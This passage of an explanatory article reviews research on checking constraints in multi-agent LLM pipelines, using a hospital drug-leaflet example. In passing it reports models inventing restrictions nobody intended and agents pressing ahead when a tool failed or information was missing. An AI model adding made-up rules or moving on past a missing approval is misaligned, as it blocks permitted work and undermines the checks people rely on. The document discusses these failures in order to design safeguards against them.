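It first decides whether a step needs checking, then selects the constraints that apply. For each constraint, one model call explains whether the result breaks it, and a second turns the explanation into a verdict. Srivastava and colleagues separated the explanation from the verdict because a single call sometimes reported a violation when its reasoning suggested otherwise. The checking calls receive a short summary of earlier results instead of the full task, since a model given the full task may try to solve it rather than check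 the answer.

With GPT-4o, RunAgent solved 81.1% of calendar-scheduling problems, compared with 75.4% when the researchers switched off its constraint checks. GPT-4o alone solved 58.3%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the system, which include running code for some steps. On trip-planning problems, RunAgent raised GPT-4o's score from 3.1% to 14.7%, still well below the 34.8% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored without RunAgent.

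RunAgent would need two changes for the leaflet. After too many failed attempts, it accepts an unchecked answer and continues, but a missing approval should stop the release. A model may also derive a rule that nobody intended, like the invented restrictions in Chu's summaries, so the pharmacist should confirm derived constraints before they enter the record.

This much checking is also slow. If deciding and selecting take one call each, and each constraint takes two, seven stages with five relevant constraints each would need 7 × (2 + 5 × 2) = 84 model calls, before any retries. Li and colleagues suggest reserving heavy checks for actions that are risky or hard to reverse. The hospital could check the claims when the sections are complete and again before release, and use a program to check the doses and word count, which takes almost no time.

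### Questions at the handoff

A record can't contain an answer that nobody has given yet. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, add a small model that reads each handoff and can put a short question to one of the agents before the work continues. They developed it from 824 logs of multi-agent runs, in which they sorted the handoff errors into four types:

- Signal corruption (36.8%) is a wrong or distorted result that later agents take as true.
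- A data gap (29.1%) is a missing detail, such as a unit or a condition.
- Referential drift (27.3%) occurs when agents use a name or reference for different things.
- A capability gap (6.8%) occurs when an agent receives a task it is not suited to.

The researchers added the questioner to four existing frameworks running on GPT-4o mini. Average scores on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. The paper's headline figure of 4.69 comes from using GPT-5 as the questioner. In one maths test, the small questioner added 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost. GPT-5 added 29% to the time and 34% to the cost, and scored only 0.24 points higher.

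One question resolved 82.5% of the data gaps but only 49.5% of the capability gaps. A gap counted as resolved if no further question seemed necessary, so these rates don't measure whether the answers were right.

In the leaflet, a questioner could notice that the notes use both "Zelmorin" and "zelmoride". It would probably not notice that the ban on comparing medicines is missing, because an outline without the ban looks complete. The two methods therefore complement each other, especially if questions about a constraint go to its owner instead of to an agent that may guess.

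### How many rules can a model follow at once?

The simplest way to use a record is to give every stage every rule, but models may follow rules less reliably when given more of them. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models by asking each for a business report that contained up to 500 specified words. When all 500 were required, the best model included only 68% of them.

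That limit is now much higher. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test in May 2026, and newer models did so well with 500 words that the test had to be made much harder. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000.

Rules of different kinds are still much harder to follow together. In Eliav's July 2026 test, models wrote essays under rules that fixed the length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and required or forbade particular words. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's essays that followed every rule fell from 94% with ten rules to 24% with 40. Gemini 3.5 Flash's share with 40 rules was 31%.

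The rules probably compete with one another, because independent failures would have caused a smaller drop. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten, about 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% of the essays with 40 rules would have been perfect. An essay with a word limit, like a 600-word leaflet, has less room for each additional required word than a report that can be any length.

Adding other rules or tasks reduces compliance with some rules far more than with others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models style rules for writing code. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time alongside five others. That model is now old, but the result shows why testing each rule separately can mislead. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 test by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving another task. Compliance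 fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. The greater danger for the leaflet's bans may therefore be that the writer never receives them.

Language models are poor at judging whether an answer follows many rules. Kutomanov cites a 2025 study in which a judge model estimated compliance with ten simultaneous instructions at 65.7%, while a program measured it at 21.3%.

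### All the rules or only the relevant ones?

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving customer-service agents their procedures. One agent received everything in a single prompt. The other received only the instructions and tools for the current step, and a program chose the next step. GPT-4o scored 0.564 out of 1 with the single prompt and 0.717 with the separate steps.

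The advantage of separate steps came entirely from conversations in which a tool failed or information was missing, where the agent with the full prompt often went ahead anyway. When the customer supplied all the information and every tool worked, GPT-4o scored 0.871 with the full prompt and 0.873 with separate steps. Separate steps seem to help mainly because a program stops the agent from moving on too soon.

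In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found something similar with GPT-5.4. They turned each company's policy into a map of required steps. One version put the whole map in the agent's prompt. In another, a second model tracked the agent's position on the map and sent it only the next step it had missed. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts.

| | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
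|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Whole map in the prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Next missing step from a second model | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The last version could also intercept an action that the agent took too early, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of sending fewer rules. That version cost about $0.40 more per conversation. A stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained less from it, going from 72% to 78% on the airline tasks.

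Someone or something must also decide which rules are relevant. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (2025) describes a model that scores each rule's relevance to the current point in a conversation from 1 to 10 and activates those that score at least 6. If such a model gave the ban on other medicines a 5 for the side-effects section, the writer would never receive that rule, which is the loss the record was supposed to prevent.

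The leaflet's list is short enough that selecting rules for each writer isn't worth that risk. The hospital can give every writer the full list and put the rules that matter most for each section at the end. If it had a manual with 300 house rules, it would have to select which ones each writer sees. The final check should still use the complete record, with a separate test for each rule where possible.

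### When the record is wrong

If the pharmacist types 50 mg instead of 5 mg into C1, every writer receives the wrong dose, and the program that compares the leaflet with the entry reports a match. A signature doesn't catch the error, because it proves only who issued the entry. Without a record, one writer might have used the correct dose from the label, and the contradiction could have alerted the editor.

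The check for C1 should therefore compare the entry with the label as well as the leaflet with the entry. A second person should confirm the most dangerous entries, because an agent reading a badly scanned label could make the same mistake as the pharmacist.

A check can also be wrong even if the rule is worded correctly. If the program for C8 only searches for the word "cure", it will pass "Zelmorin stops migraines". Before using each check on real leaflets, the hospital can find such errors by testing it on a few sentences that break the rule and a few that don't.

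*Repair as Representational Work* (2026) proposes a record of constraints for AI-assisted programming. A constraint is added only after the user has confirmed that an output satisfies it. Each entry includes the test that established this and the point in the conversation where it happened, and the user can retire the entry later. Nobody has yet tested whether the record reduces the user's work.

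The writers need the leaflet's dose before they start, so recording it only after an output is confirmed would be too late. Waiting for confirmation would suit preferences that emerge during editing, such as the clinician's ban on the word "cure". She could see the rule applied to a real sentence before it binds every later draft, and drop it if a future leaflet has to explain that Zelmorin does not cure migraine.
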